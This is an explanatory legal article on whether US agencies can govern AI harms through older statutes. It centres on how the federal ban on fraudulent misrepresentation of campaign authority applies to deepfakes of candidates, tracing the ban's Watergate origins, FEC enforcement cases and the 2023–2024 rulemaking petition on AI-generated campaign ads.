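# Can regulators govern AI through statutes written before AI existed?

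## How can an old statute cover a new technology?

United States agencies have responded to many harms done with AI by applying laws that Congress passed before those systems existed. Officials have turned to statutes on robocalls, deceptive selling, discrimination, national security and campaign finance, with uneven results. An "older statute" here means a law passed before the AI use it is now applied to, and without that use in mind.

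Election law provides the longest-running example. Section 30124 of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the main federal law on campaign money, bans fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-seat agency that enforces FECA in civil cases, has had to consider whether that ban covers deepfakes of candidates. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The ban's drafters were not thinking of cloned voices, but that matters little because American courts do not require legislators to have foreseen everything a law will cover. Courts consider what the words mean, who has the power to apply them, and how much power that person is claiming.

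### How an agency gets its power

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, a grant that lawyers call a delegation. Congress typically writes a prohibition or sets a goal and names an agency to administer it, and it may authorize the agency to fill in the details. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, gives expertise as perhaps the most important reason to delegate: agency staff can work out the particulars of a program that Congress has only outlined. Congress can take the power back by amending the statute, repealing a regulation or refusing money to carry it out. Critics object that the officials who write regulations answer to voters less directly than members of Congress do, and may stray from what Congress intended. More precise statutes would narrow the officials' discretion,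 but it is hard to write precisely about a technology that does not exist yet.

An agency can apply its statute to something new through several instruments. The one with the most legal force is a regulation, which the agency adopts through rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, cites its legal authority, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answers them, and publishes a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. A valid regulation binds people and courts as a statute does. It can also create duties that are not in the statute, if Congress delegated the power to create them. For instance, an agency with suitable authority over advertising might require every advertisement with a synthetic voice to carry an AI label, meaning a statement that AI generated or altered the content. A court can strike down a regulation if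 the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step, violated a constitutional right or acted arbitrarily.

An interpretive rule is an agency's published reading of a law. The agency can issue it without notice or comment, but it carries no legal force, as Sheffner explains in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. For example, an agency that regulates advertising could announce that its existing ban on misleading advertisements covers those with cloned voices. An advertiser who ignored the announcement would be liable only if a court read the ban itself to cover the advertisement. The announcement may still change behavior, since advertisers can infer from it what the agency is likely to investigate. Later officials can withdraw it about as easily as the agency issued it.

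The agency can also take action against one offender without making a general statement first. Some agencies bring such cases to court. Many can decide disputes themselves and, like a common-law court, announce a general principle in their decisions. *Rules and Rulemaking* notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld this practice. The order binds the party to the case, and everyone else reads it as a sign of how the next case will go. Enforcement tests an old law against real facts, but it comes after the harm and deals with one defendant at a time.

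### Neutral and specific drafting

Traffic law illustrates two ways legislators can write rules that apply to new technology. A ban on careless driving is technology-neutral because it forbids an act or a result however the driver brings it about. It covers someone reading a newspaper at the wheel in 1960 and someone typing a message in 2026. A ban on holding a mobile phone while driving is technology-specific because it regulates the use of a named device. Drivers know exactly what to avoid, and the police can enforce the ban without arguing over what counts as careless, but it doesn't cover a driver absorbed in a film on the dashboard screen.

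Technology-neutral statutes stay applicable longer, but they do so by leaving disputes about particular cases for later. Everyone can agree that a ban on fraud applies to fraud committed with AI and still disagree about whether a particular deepfake is fraud.

### What the words meant, and what they now fit

Courts start with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words at the time of enactment. That meaning stays fixed, but new things can fall within it. *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. United States* (1926) concerned railroad cars introduced after Congress passed its railroad land-grant acts. The cars' novelty did not exclude them from the acts, because, the Supreme Court reasoned, the application of a provision "may well embrace new conditions and new instrumentalities" that come within its terms.

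The same method can also exclude things from a statute. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether a 1930s tax on railroad employees' pay in "money" applied to pay in stock. People sell stock for money every day, and four justices would have upheld the tax on stock, but the other five held that "money" does not include it.

A more recent case is closer to the position of an agency facing AI. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that will fire a projectile or can readily be converted to do so, along with their frames and receivers. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau issued a rule applying the Act to kits of parts from which a buyer can assemble an untraceable gun at home. The Supreme Court described these kits as a new product and upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The challengers had attacked the rule on its face, arguing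 that the kits fell outside the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven justices concluded that the Act covers at least some of the kits, which was enough to defeat that challenge. A court can therefore apply an old statute to part of a new category and leave the rest for later cases. Deepfakes look like such a category. A labelled satire and a forged phone call from a candidate can both be deepfakes, but a law against fraud might well cover only the phone call.

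### Who decides what the words mean

For forty years, judicial deference made it easier for agencies to apply old statutes to new technologies. Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, a court had to accept an agency's permissible interpretation of a silent or ambiguous statute, even if the court would have read the text differently. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies work and how courts review them, leaves questions of law to judges. In their view, ambiguity does not implicitly give power to the agency, and every statute has a best reading that the court must find for itself.

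A court may still consider an agency's interpretation of a statute, and gives it more weight if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has held to it since. This helps little with AI, because an agency's first interpretation is likely to come decades after enactment. Factual expertise is more useful. The Supreme Court accepted that an interpretation may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's competence, and how convincingly software can clone a voice seems to be such a fact. Some statutes also expressly delegate discretion, telling an agency to define a term by regulation or to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency stayed within them and reasoned its way to its decision. Two agencies with similarly worded prohibitions can therefore have quite different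 amounts of discretion, depending on whether Congress also gave them the power to define the terms.

How much the end of *Chevron* deference matters for AI is disputed. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, as reported by The New Republic, listed the rules that will constrain AI development among the matters now at stake. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* expected slower and perhaps smaller effects, noting that the Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016 and that earlier rulings stand. Courts also no longer owe deference to an agency's narrow reading of its own statute, such as a conclusion that the statute does not cover deepfakes.

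### When the claim is very large

Some readings face a further obstacle, the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court's leading statement of it is *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The agency could set emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". It had used this provision only a handful of times since 1970, always for measures that make a given plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it read "system" to include moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables across the grid, and projected that coal's share of production would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

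Six justices rejected the plan. They held that in extraordinary cases an agency needs more than a plausible textual basis and must show "clear congressional authorization". They considered this case extraordinary because the agency had relied on an old, little-used provision to claim a power nobody had found in it before, the economic and political stakes were enormous, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a program. The Court said its ruling followed earlier ones against the regulation of tobacco as a drug, a nationwide halt to evictions, and a vaccinate-or-test order covering 84 million people.

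The doctrine came up again in February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a case about tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Donald Trump relied on those words to tax imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that all six joined rests on ordinary interpretation. The Act lists the president's powers in nine verbs and never mentions duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

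The Court split three ways on the major questions doctrine, with three justices in each group. Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, would also have struck down the tariffs under the doctrine because Congress had not clearly authorized them. Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the usual tools of statutory interpretation gave the same answer. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, found the authorization clear and argued that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that none of these passages is binding precedent.

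The major questions doctrine still has majority support on the Court. *West Virginia* remains good law, and the three dissenters in the tariff case had all joined it. A domestic agency that makes an ambitious claim of authority should still expect resistance from six justices, though they disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch considers it a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, while Barrett, who considers it simply common-sense reading in context, worries that his version could lead judges to adopt inferior interpretations. The difference would matter in a case where the best reading of an old law favors the agency but the law is not explicit. The doctrine's application to foreign affairs is even less settled. Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs because only Congress has the peacetime power to impose them, and that reasoning does not obviously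 extend to every security measure a president might take.

### Modest and sweeping readings

Ordinary meaning and *Loper Bright* apply to every reading of a statute. The major questions doctrine applies only to sweeping readings. The Supreme Court said in 2022 that, in the ordinary case, the nature of the power claimed has no great effect on the analysis. Suppose an agency that polices fraud brings a case against a caller who cloned a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother. The agency already has power over this kind of wrong, so it needs only to show that the statute's words cover the call. Now suppose the same agency decides that its ban on fraud lets it license every AI model before release, because any model might help someone commit fraud. It would be claiming a new power over an entire industry, based on a statute about something else.

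Many proposals fall between those two, and no decision draws the line. A Cato Institute commentary on the 2022 case, *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticized the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance. But one argument from the tariff ruling should be weaker against a modest reading of an old law to cover AI. The majority treated the fact that no president had used the claimed power in half a century as strong evidence against it. Tariffs already existed in 1977, so presidents could have used the power all along. An agency could not have brought deepfake cases before deepfakes existed, so the absence of earlier cases is not evidence that it lacks the power to bring them.

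### Four questions for every law

A law can look well suited to an AI harm and still fail at any of four points.

1. Does the text cover the act? An AI-made fake may be harmful, and dishonest too, without being the particular thing that the statute forbids.

2. Does it cover the actor? Many older statutes bind only certain people, such as candidates, sellers or employers, and whoever made the fake may be none of these. The website that carried it is often out of reach as well, because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

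3. Can the agency act in practice? It needs staff, money, a defendant it can find and, in some agencies, votes. The FEC cannot act without four.

4. Does the Constitution allow it? Even false speech has some protection under the First Amendment, and a law that restricts speech for its content will usually face strict scrutiny, the test under which a restriction survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. State laws run a separate risk, preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it.

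## What does federal law on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns prohibit?

Section 30124 bans impersonation. Part (a) forbids a federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, from posing as acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Part (b) forbids anyone from posing as acting for a candidate or party to raise money. Neither part stops a campaign from lying about an opponent's record, provided it does not mislead people about who is speaking.

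### The letters behind the law

This ban is newer than FECA itself, which dates from 1971. It grew out of the 1972 presidential race, when an agent of President Richard Nixon's campaign released documents on Senator Edmund Muskie's campaign letterhead. The documents falsely accused two other senators, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Jackson, of "bizarre personal conduct". The FEC's *General Counsel's Report #11*, which the agency's lawyers wrote for a later enforcement case, traces the law to these documents and to other "dirty tricks" revealed in the Watergate hearings.

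The Senate's Watergate committee recommended a ban covering "any individual" who falsely claimed to represent a federal candidate in order to interfere with an election, according to a 2021 statement by two FEC commissioners. Public Citizen's *Second Submission* (2023), a petition to apply the law to deepfakes, reprints the statement. Congress enacted a narrower ban. *Public Law 93-443* (1974) made the misrepresentation a crime only for candidates and their employees and agents, punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In May 1976 Congress moved the ban into FECA in nearly the same words, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021). The FEC could then pursue violations in civil cases and refer knowing and willful ones to the Justice Department.

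Congress added part (b) in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, and it took effect that November. The provision's sponsor, Senator Bill Nelson, was responding to complaints about people who had collected donations "by posing as political committees or candidates". These people usually had no connection to a rival campaign, so the 1970s ban did not apply to them.

### What the FEC has to prove

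The two parts have parallel elements, and a case fails if any one of them is missing.

| Element | Part (a) | Part (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can violate it | A federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent | Anyone |
| The false claim | To be speaking, writing or otherwise acting for another candidate or a party | To be speaking, writing or otherwise acting for any candidate or party |
| The setting | A matter damaging to the candidate or party whose name the offender borrows | A request for contributions or donations |
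| State of mind | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |

Each part also forbids willfully joining a plan to break it. In part (a), this ban applies only to the people covered by the part's opening words, so an outsider who helps with a candidate's scheme does not violate part (a) unless the outsider counts as the candidate's agent.

The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.16, repeats the statute almost word for word, so it clarifies very little. The agency's published explanation of the regulation, from 2002, is more useful. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, by the FEC's chairman in 2024, quotes two passages from it. In one, the FEC explained that a communication is on a "damaging" matter if the offender intends it to suppress votes for the candidate or party being impersonated. In the other, it gave an example of a violation, in which a candidate sends letters containing statements that damage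 an opponent and fraudulently attributes the letters to that opponent.

### Candidates who pose as the other side

Three days before the November 1998 election, thousands of Democratic households in California received a letter from a nonexistent "East Bay Democratic Committee". The supposed committee complained that the local Democratic congresswoman, Ellen Tauscher, had abandoned President Bill Clinton by voting for an impeachment inquiry. It assured readers that she would win anyway and that not voting for her was the best way to send her a message. The letter was signed with the name of George Miller, a Democratic congressman from the neighboring district who supported Tauscher.

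The FEC's lawyers attributed about 40,000 mailings and 10,000 phone calls to the campaign of her Republican opponent, Charles Ball, though they found no evidence that Ball himself took part. They concluded that his campaign manager, who denied any involvement, had stockpiled stamps and avoided using a postage meter because investigators can trace meters. They recommended finding against the campaign and referring the manager to the Justice Department.

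The defense in this case, MUR 4919, challenged nearly every element of part (a). (MUR stands for Matter Under Review, the FEC's label for an enforcement case.) The manager argued that nobody can impersonate a committee that does not exist. The FEC's lawyers replied that anyone could then escape the law by slightly altering a real committee's name. The campaign argued that the FEC must prove everything a private plaintiff would in a fraud suit, including that voters relied on the letter and that harm resulted. The lawyers read the word "damaging" to mean able to cause damage, and wrote that the law would be virtually impossible to enforce if they had to show that the letter changed votes. To the objection that neither the campaign committee nor the manager was a candidate, they replied that the committee was the candidate's agent and the manager was the committee's. These are the positions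 of FEC staff, not a court's ruling, but they fit the text well, and without them part (a) would apply to hardly anyone.

Intent is harder to establish. The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect Republicans to the House, once sent out a mailer that purported to come from an opposing candidate and described his profligate spending in Washington. In 1993 the FEC found that the mailer was a misrepresentation but not a fraudulent one, because it was satire and the NRCC had not meant to deceive anyone about its source (MUR 3690). The NRCC's postmark and return address were on the front, and a disclaimer accurately stated who had paid for the mailer, although the print was so small that it broke FECA's separate rules on disclaimers.

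In August 2000, the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, the Republican opponent of Representative Loretta Sanchez, mailed a letter whose letterhead and return address both named the "Orange County Democrats". Its three signers said they were "shocked and outraged" that Sanchez planned a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion, and they invited readers to take a look at Tuchman. The campaign disclosed that it had sent the letter only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope.

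The FEC's lawyers thought even that disclaimer was enough to rule out an intent to deceive. The commissioners disagreed, voting four to two that there was reason to believe the campaign had violated part (a), a preliminary finding that normally opens an investigation. In *Statement of Reasons*, Weintraub, McDonald and colleagues, writing for the majority, agreed that a disclaimer usually negates the intent to deceive, but said that it has to be effective and that a typical reader would have overlooked this one. They called violations of the ban among the "most egregious transgressions" of FECA and promised to make them a top enforcement priority.

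However, nobody paid a penalty. The FEC's *MUR #5089* records a unanimous vote to take no further action and a 3–3 deadlock on a separate charge under the disclaimer rules. By then it was 2004, and the people involved had apparently left federal politics. The four commissioners also accepted that some of those people might have read earlier decisions to mean that any disclaimer was enough.

In 2012, Doug LaMalfa and Sam Aanestad, both Republicans, were competing for a House seat in California when a website appeared that severely criticized Aanestad. He blamed LaMalfa's campaign, as News & Review's *Web of deceit* reported. According to the Lassen County Times (2012), the site was falsely attributed to a third candidate in the race. The FEC's 2014 analysis (MUR 6578) nevertheless concluded that part (a) did not apply, because the site damaged Aanestad but did not suggest that he was its source.

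The wording supports that conclusion, because the matter must be damaging to "such other candidate", meaning the one the offender claims to speak for. The law's history supports it less. The Muskie documents also attacked two people in the name of a third. They would violate part (a) only because they could hurt Muskie as well, by making him appear responsible for a smear. The FEC's lawyers made the same argument about George Miller, who looked disloyal to a fellow Democrat because of a letter supposedly from him. The argument could be made about any candidate whose name appears on someone else's attack site.

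Part (a) does not apply to a group that acts independently of every candidate. Bill Durston, who ran for Congress in California in 2006, complained that a mailer from a group called Democratic Voters Choice had misled voters and hurt his chances. The FEC found no reason to believe that the group had engaged in fraudulent misrepresentation, noting in its legal analysis (MUR 5886) that a violation requires a misrepresentation by a candidate or a candidate's employees or agents.

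### Fundraisers who pose as campaigns

Part (b) has no such limit on defendants, and it has produced the clearest court victory. In *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), a federal district court in Texas ruled against the founder of the Republican Victory Committee, who had raised nearly $50,000 by presenting it as an official representative of the Republican Party. She admitted knowing that people were confused. Some asked the people making calls for her about the Republican National Committee or the Bush-Cheney campaign, and some sent checks made out to those organizations. The court found without a trial that she had acted knowingly and willfully. It based its decision on her intent and her false claim of identity, which it found in the "clear implication" of her appeals. Its test for fraud was whether the scheme was "reasonably calculated" to deceive people of ordinary prudence.

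The section does not cover lies about how the money will be spent. In 2012 Representative Allen West's campaign complained about four political committees that had raised funds using his name and photograph without his permission, and had spent little or nothing on anything but more fundraising. The FEC plainly disapproved, but it found no violation. The committees had registered and filed reports, and their appeals carried disclaimers that, though flawed, identified them. Another federal court in Texas confirmed this limit in *United States v. Prall* (2019). In the line that Cooksey quotes, it held that the section does not govern fraudulent fundraising in general but "governs fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority".

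Americans for Sensible Solutions PAC tested the same limit on a much smaller scale. David Garrett told the FEC's lawyers he had set up the committee as a joke. He opened a Twitter account called "TrumpHuizenga2016", after Donald Trump and Representative Bill Huizenga, and similar pages for at least 33 candidates. He collected $432.47 and spent it on web hosting, bank fees, parking, restaurants and iTunes. He copied one page's disclaimer from another committee's website. It named the wrong congressman, denying any coordination with Trump or Adam Kinzinger.

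In 2018 the FEC found reason to believe that the committee had violated part (b) (MUR 7140). The FEC's lawyers later recommended a finding against Garrett personally and settlement talks, but the commissioners did not approve this and dismissed the case as a matter of discretion. Two of them, Allen Dickerson and James Trainor, also thought the charge was legally wrong. They wrote that Garrett had misled donors about how he would use their money but had not posed as anyone's agent, because he had given the committee's real name and marked several pages "unofficial". The dismissal settled no legal question, and the reasoning is that of only two of the six commissioners.

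Other laws can sometimes fill this gap. Ken Cuccinelli, a candidate for governor of Virginia, sued a committee that had raised money in his name. His claims included violations of federal and state advertising law, and he settled for $85,000. But the FEC cannot bring such suits. In 2016, 2017 and 2018 it asked Congress to extend its authority to lies about the use of donations, and by 2021 Congress had not done so.

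### How much a disclaimer protects

In nearly all these cases, one of the first things the FEC looked for was a disclaimer. In February 2018, Commissioner Lee Goodman tried to turn this habit into a doctrine. In a policy statement that Public Citizen also attached to its petition, he argued that a proper disclaimer creates a strong presumption against misrepresentation because it discloses what an impersonator hides. It identifies who paid for the message and, if no candidate authorized it, says so.

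Goodman's main concern was freedom of speech. Groups that support a candidate routinely use the candidate's name, picture and life story, often with a generic red, white and blue logo. If each of these counted as impersonation, he wrote, many organizations would risk breaking the law simply by campaigning for someone. He wanted an objective test that did not depend on what a particular listener believed, and he expected citizens to take some responsibility for reading disclaimers. He also objected to borrowing the definition of fraud from mail fraud cases, as the *Novacek* court had, because mail fraud does not require a false claim of identity.

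An explicit false claim of identity in a message can be misrepresentation even when the disclaimer is accurate. Without an adequate disclaimer, implicit claims may be enough. In one matter, the FEC decided that a series of implicit claims, taken together, had probably led reasonable people to think that a group called Californians for Change was acting for Senator Barack Obama. A false disclaimer is itself misrepresentation. Goodman's example was a 2004 website that imitated John Kerry's official one and claimed that Kerry's campaign had paid for and authorized it.

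The statement is not binding. The FEC never adopted it, and the agency's page *Lee E. Goodman* lists it as one commissioner's policy statement, dated nine days after his resignation letter. It has still had some influence. HC4P, the group behind hc4president.org, relied on it in its defense, arguing that requiring disclaimers was pointless if the FEC then judged each website ad hoc. But the presumption doesn't guarantee that commissioners will agree. They split 2–2 in the FEC's *MUR #6802*, a complaint that the NRCC had violated part (b).

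Goodman was writing about part (b), and his statement of the presumption refers to a "solicitation". When Cooksey quoted it in a 2024 discussion of part (a), he replaced that word with "[communication]". Extending the presumption to part (a) is reasonable, since Goodman drew on part (a) cases such as the NRCC mailer, and the four commissioners in the Matta Tuchman case had accepted much the same principle. But they and Goodman explained that case differently. Weintraub and colleagues thought the disclaimer failed because readers would miss it, so larger print in a better place might have been enough. Goodman cited the case as one where an explicit falsehood overrode the disclaimer. On his account, even a prominent disclaimer might have failed because the letterhead still named the wrong sender.

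## Does a deepfake of an opponent break that law?

A candidate who fakes a clip of an opponent and passes it off as the opponent's own message violates part (a), as both sides in the FEC dispute accepted. They disagreed about a candidate who runs the same clip in an attack ad and discloses paying for it. Part (a) forbids candidates to misrepresent themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate, and a person can speak for someone else in more than one sense.

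### The argument for a broad reading

In June 2023 the FEC declined to seek public comment on a petition from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Public Citizen submitted a new version that July, asking the agency to state in its regulation on part (a) that the ban covers deliberately false AI-generated content about a rival. *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation" Applies* (2023) cited two recent examples. A fake news outlet on Twitter had posted audio in which a cloned voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seemed to condone police brutality. Governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci, a federal health official whose handling of COVID-19 some conservatives had criticized. The FEC has no authority over city elections, so only the DeSantis images could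 have violated part (a).

A deepfake shows a candidate saying something the candidate never said. Public Citizen argues that the rival campaign that made the clip wrote those words, so it is speaking "for" the candidate while hiding that it is the true speaker. Public Citizen considers the clip fraudulent because the campaign wants voters to believe it, and the campaign intends it to damage the candidate. On this broad reading, a campaign can violate part (a) without ever claiming to work for its opponent.

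Ordinary English allows this reading. Someone who says "don't speak for me" may be objecting to a person who claimed to represent them, or to a person who attributed words to them that they never said.

The petition would not have restricted ordinary uses of AI in campaigning. It would also have exempted any deepfake with a prominent label stating that it was AI-generated and that the events shown were not real, as well as parody, because a parodist does not intend to deceive.

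In a comment that October, Public Citizen checked deepfakes against the factors in Lee Goodman's 2018 policy statement, which include believability and intent to deceive. It proposed that the FEC presume intent, since deceiving voters is the purpose of a deceptive deepfake. A campaign could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had forwarded someone else's clip in good faith and with reasonable care. Part (a) creates no such presumption, so the FEC would still have to prove fraud, although a realistic fake with no label would be good evidence of it.

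Public Citizen conceded in its July petition that people could still find flaws in deepfakes if they examined them carefully, and Cooksey used that concession against it in September 2024. The concession matters little under *Novacek*, where the test is whether a scheme could deceive people of ordinary prudence, because such people do not usually search a campaign ad for digital flaws.

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), two groups that work on elections and democratic institutions, supported the petition and argued that part (a) has never depended on which tool a campaign uses, since it could commit the same fraud with Photoshop or a voice actor. The groups also argued that a regulation would provide the clear notice that some commissioners had themselves called for. In earlier cases, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor had written that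 due process requires clear notice of what the law forbids before the FEC enforces it.

The petition had asked only for a change to the regulation on part (a). The Brennan Center (2023), a law and policy institute, asked for a rule that also covered fake candidates in other people's fundraising appeals. That addition has firmer support in the statute's text, because part (b) applies to everyone.

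Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023) said that Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign had run fake Edmund Muskie ads supporting the Cuban government. A Nixon aide today could generate a video of Muskie saying the same thing and pay a social network to run it. The clinics also imagined many chatbots posing as Muskie campaign workers. Both examples are persuasive, but mostly because the fake seems to come from Muskie's side. They show that using AI does not exempt an impersonator from the law, which opponents of the petition did not dispute.

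### The argument for a narrow reading

Dickerson gave the main reply at an FEC meeting in August 2023. According to Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*, he said the law is about "fraudulently pretending that you, yourself represent or work for another candidate". In his view, it does not cover a false claim that an opponent said or did something.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) applied this to the Fauci images. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* summarizes the RNC's argument that the DeSantis campaign had not violated the law because it had not impersonated Trump or claimed to act for his campaign. The Democratic National Committee took the opposite view of the FEC's authority. Holtzman Vogel, a Washington law firm, stressed that it was not defending such ads, but wrote that "not everything that seems wrong or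 immoral is prohibited by that statute" and that Congress could act if enough people wanted a law.

The grammar of part (a) supports the narrow reading. The offender must misrepresent "himself", or an organization under his control, as speaking for someone else. A campaign that airs a fake clip of its opponent under its own name misrepresents the opponent, but it is less clear that it misrepresents itself. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy summarize the rule as a ban on misrepresenting that another candidate is speaking. Their summary leaves out the requirement that the offender misrepresent himself or his organization, which makes the broad reading much easier to defend.

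Public Citizen could answer that the campaign misrepresents itself by presenting its own words as its opponent's. But a reporter who invents a quotation does the same, and nobody would ordinarily say that he had posed as a representative of the person he quoted.

Trainor wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way* (2024) that FECA does not prohibit general untruthfulness in ads, such as false statements about a candidate's voting record. Public Citizen agreed that the law does not cover lies of that kind, so his example does not settle the harder case of a deepfake of an opponent.

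### Six examples

Suppose Jones and Smith are running against each other for Congress, and someone makes a realistic clip in which Smith appears to admit taking a bribe. The table applies each reading to that clip and to two variations.

| Example | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's campaign posts the clip on an account that appears to be Smith's | Violates part (a) | Violates part (a) |
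| Jones's campaign runs the clip in an ad with a clear and accurate disclaimer | Violates part (a) | No violation, though Smith may have a defamation claim |
| Jones's campaign runs the same ad with a prominent AI label as well | No violation, because the label removes the deception | No violation |
| A super PAC independent of Jones runs the clip | Part (a) does not apply | Part (a) does not apply |
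| Someone uses a clone of Smith's voice to ask for donations to Smith, and keeps the money | Violates part (b) | Violates part (b) |
| A private satirist, who is not raising money, posts an obvious parody of Smith | No violation | No violation |

The two readings differ only on the ad that has a disclaimer but no AI label. That case is important because a campaign would normally run an attack ad that way.

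Neither reading of part (a) covers super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their ads with a candidate. Public Citizen conceded this in October 2023. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy called the gap unacceptably large and said only Congress could fill it.

Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, had already released audio in which an AI version of Trump's voice attacked Governor Kim Reynolds of Iowa. Trump had written those words on social media but had never spoken them, so even under the broad reading, it would have been unclear whether the audio broke the law if DeSantis's own campaign had released it.

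The fundraising example is simple only if the cloned voice itself asks for the money. Around the 2020 election, a committee called Campaign for a Conservative Majority made robocalls that opened with a recording of Trump saying, "Hi, this is Donald Trump, and I'm running for the presidency". A narrator then named the committee and asked Trump's supporters to press 3 and contribute. The Federal Election Commission's lawyers said in their *First General Counsel's Report* that the voice and the wording suggested an intent to mislead listeners. They recommended finding reason to believe that the committee had knowingly and willfully violated part (b).

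Trainor and Dickerson disagreed in a 2025 statement, writing that the greeting did not claim Trump's authorization and that the rest of the call identified the committee. Their reasoning would apply equally to a greeting in a cloned voice. It would be much harder to apply if the cloned voice said "please give to my campaign", because the request itself would contain the false claim.

The satirist violates neither part of the law. Part (a) does not apply to private citizens, and an obvious parody does not involve fraud. Part (b) does not apply because the satirist is not asking for contributions.

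### Who paid and who spoke

Public Citizen answered the argument from disclaimers by comparing a leaflet with a deepfake. If Jones distributes a leaflet stating that Smith believes the sun revolves around the earth, voters know that Jones is making the claim, and Smith can deny it. If Jones posts a deepfake of Smith saying so, a notice that Jones distributed the video does not tell voters that Smith never said it, but an AI label does.

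This is right about what viewers learn. Attack ads often contain real footage of an opponent, so a voter would expect to see "paid for by Jones" under a genuine clip. The disclaimer corrects any mistake about who paid for the ad, but not the mistaken belief that the opponent said those words. It could even make the clip more credible by making the ad look like any other.

An AI label, by contrast, doesn't identify who made a video. Suppose Jones's campaign posts a fake video, labelled as AI-generated, on an account that appears to belong to Smith's campaign. Viewers know that the footage is artificial, but they may think Smith's staff made it. On the narrow reading, this could still violate part (a), because the video falsely appears to come from Smith's campaign. The petition's exemption for labelled content would need an exception for such a case. The Harvard clinics came close to this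 view when they wrote that an AI label makes a violation less likely, especially alongside a disclaimer identifying who paid.

The legal question is whether part (a) covers both mistakes or only the one about the source. In *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, a draft decision on the petition, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024) proposed that the FEC explicitly adopt the narrow view. They wrote that ads which "distort or even fabricate" a candidate's statements or actions are generally lawful if a proper disclaimer identifies the true source.

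Cooksey later cited two old cases for this, but they support it less than he suggested. The NRCC mailer was satire, so the FEC did not have to consider an invented statement that voters were meant to believe. The LaMalfa case was about a website that named the wrong source, not an ad with an honest disclaimer.

The cases in which a disclaimer did not protect the sender also give Public Citizen little help, because they too were about deception over who the sender was. The Federal Election Commission turned down the petition in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024). That notice does not include the sentence about fabricated statements, and it leaves the application of the law to individual cases.

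### How far the broad reading would go

The broad reading is hard to limit to deepfakes. Part (a) applies regardless of technology, so if a campaign speaks "for" its opponent by inventing a video, it arguably does the same by printing an invented quotation in a leaflet. Public Citizen's phrase "falsely putting words into another candidate's mouth" describes both. A rule that covered every invented quotation would require the FEC to judge a very common type of campaign lie.

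Public Citizen tried to distinguish deepfakes from other false speech by how they present the falsehood. It argued that a candidate can rebut a claim about her beliefs, but can answer a realistic recording only with a denial that sounds self-interested, which voters must weigh against what they think they saw and heard. This explains why deepfakes may be more harmful than other lies, but not how the words "speaking for" distinguish a fake recording from a fake quotation. The word "fraudulently" might help distinguish them, since a recording is more likely to deceive people, but plenty of people believe printed quotations too.

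The law is also harder to apply to fake actions than to fake speech. When a campaign invents a speech, it has at least written the words, so it makes some sense to call the campaign the true speaker. When DeSantis's campaign posted fake images of Trump hugging Fauci, it made a false picture of Trump but didn't perform the act it attributed to him, so saying it was "acting for" Trump is more of a stretch. These images, the petition's only example from a federal race, are therefore one of the weaker cases for its theory.

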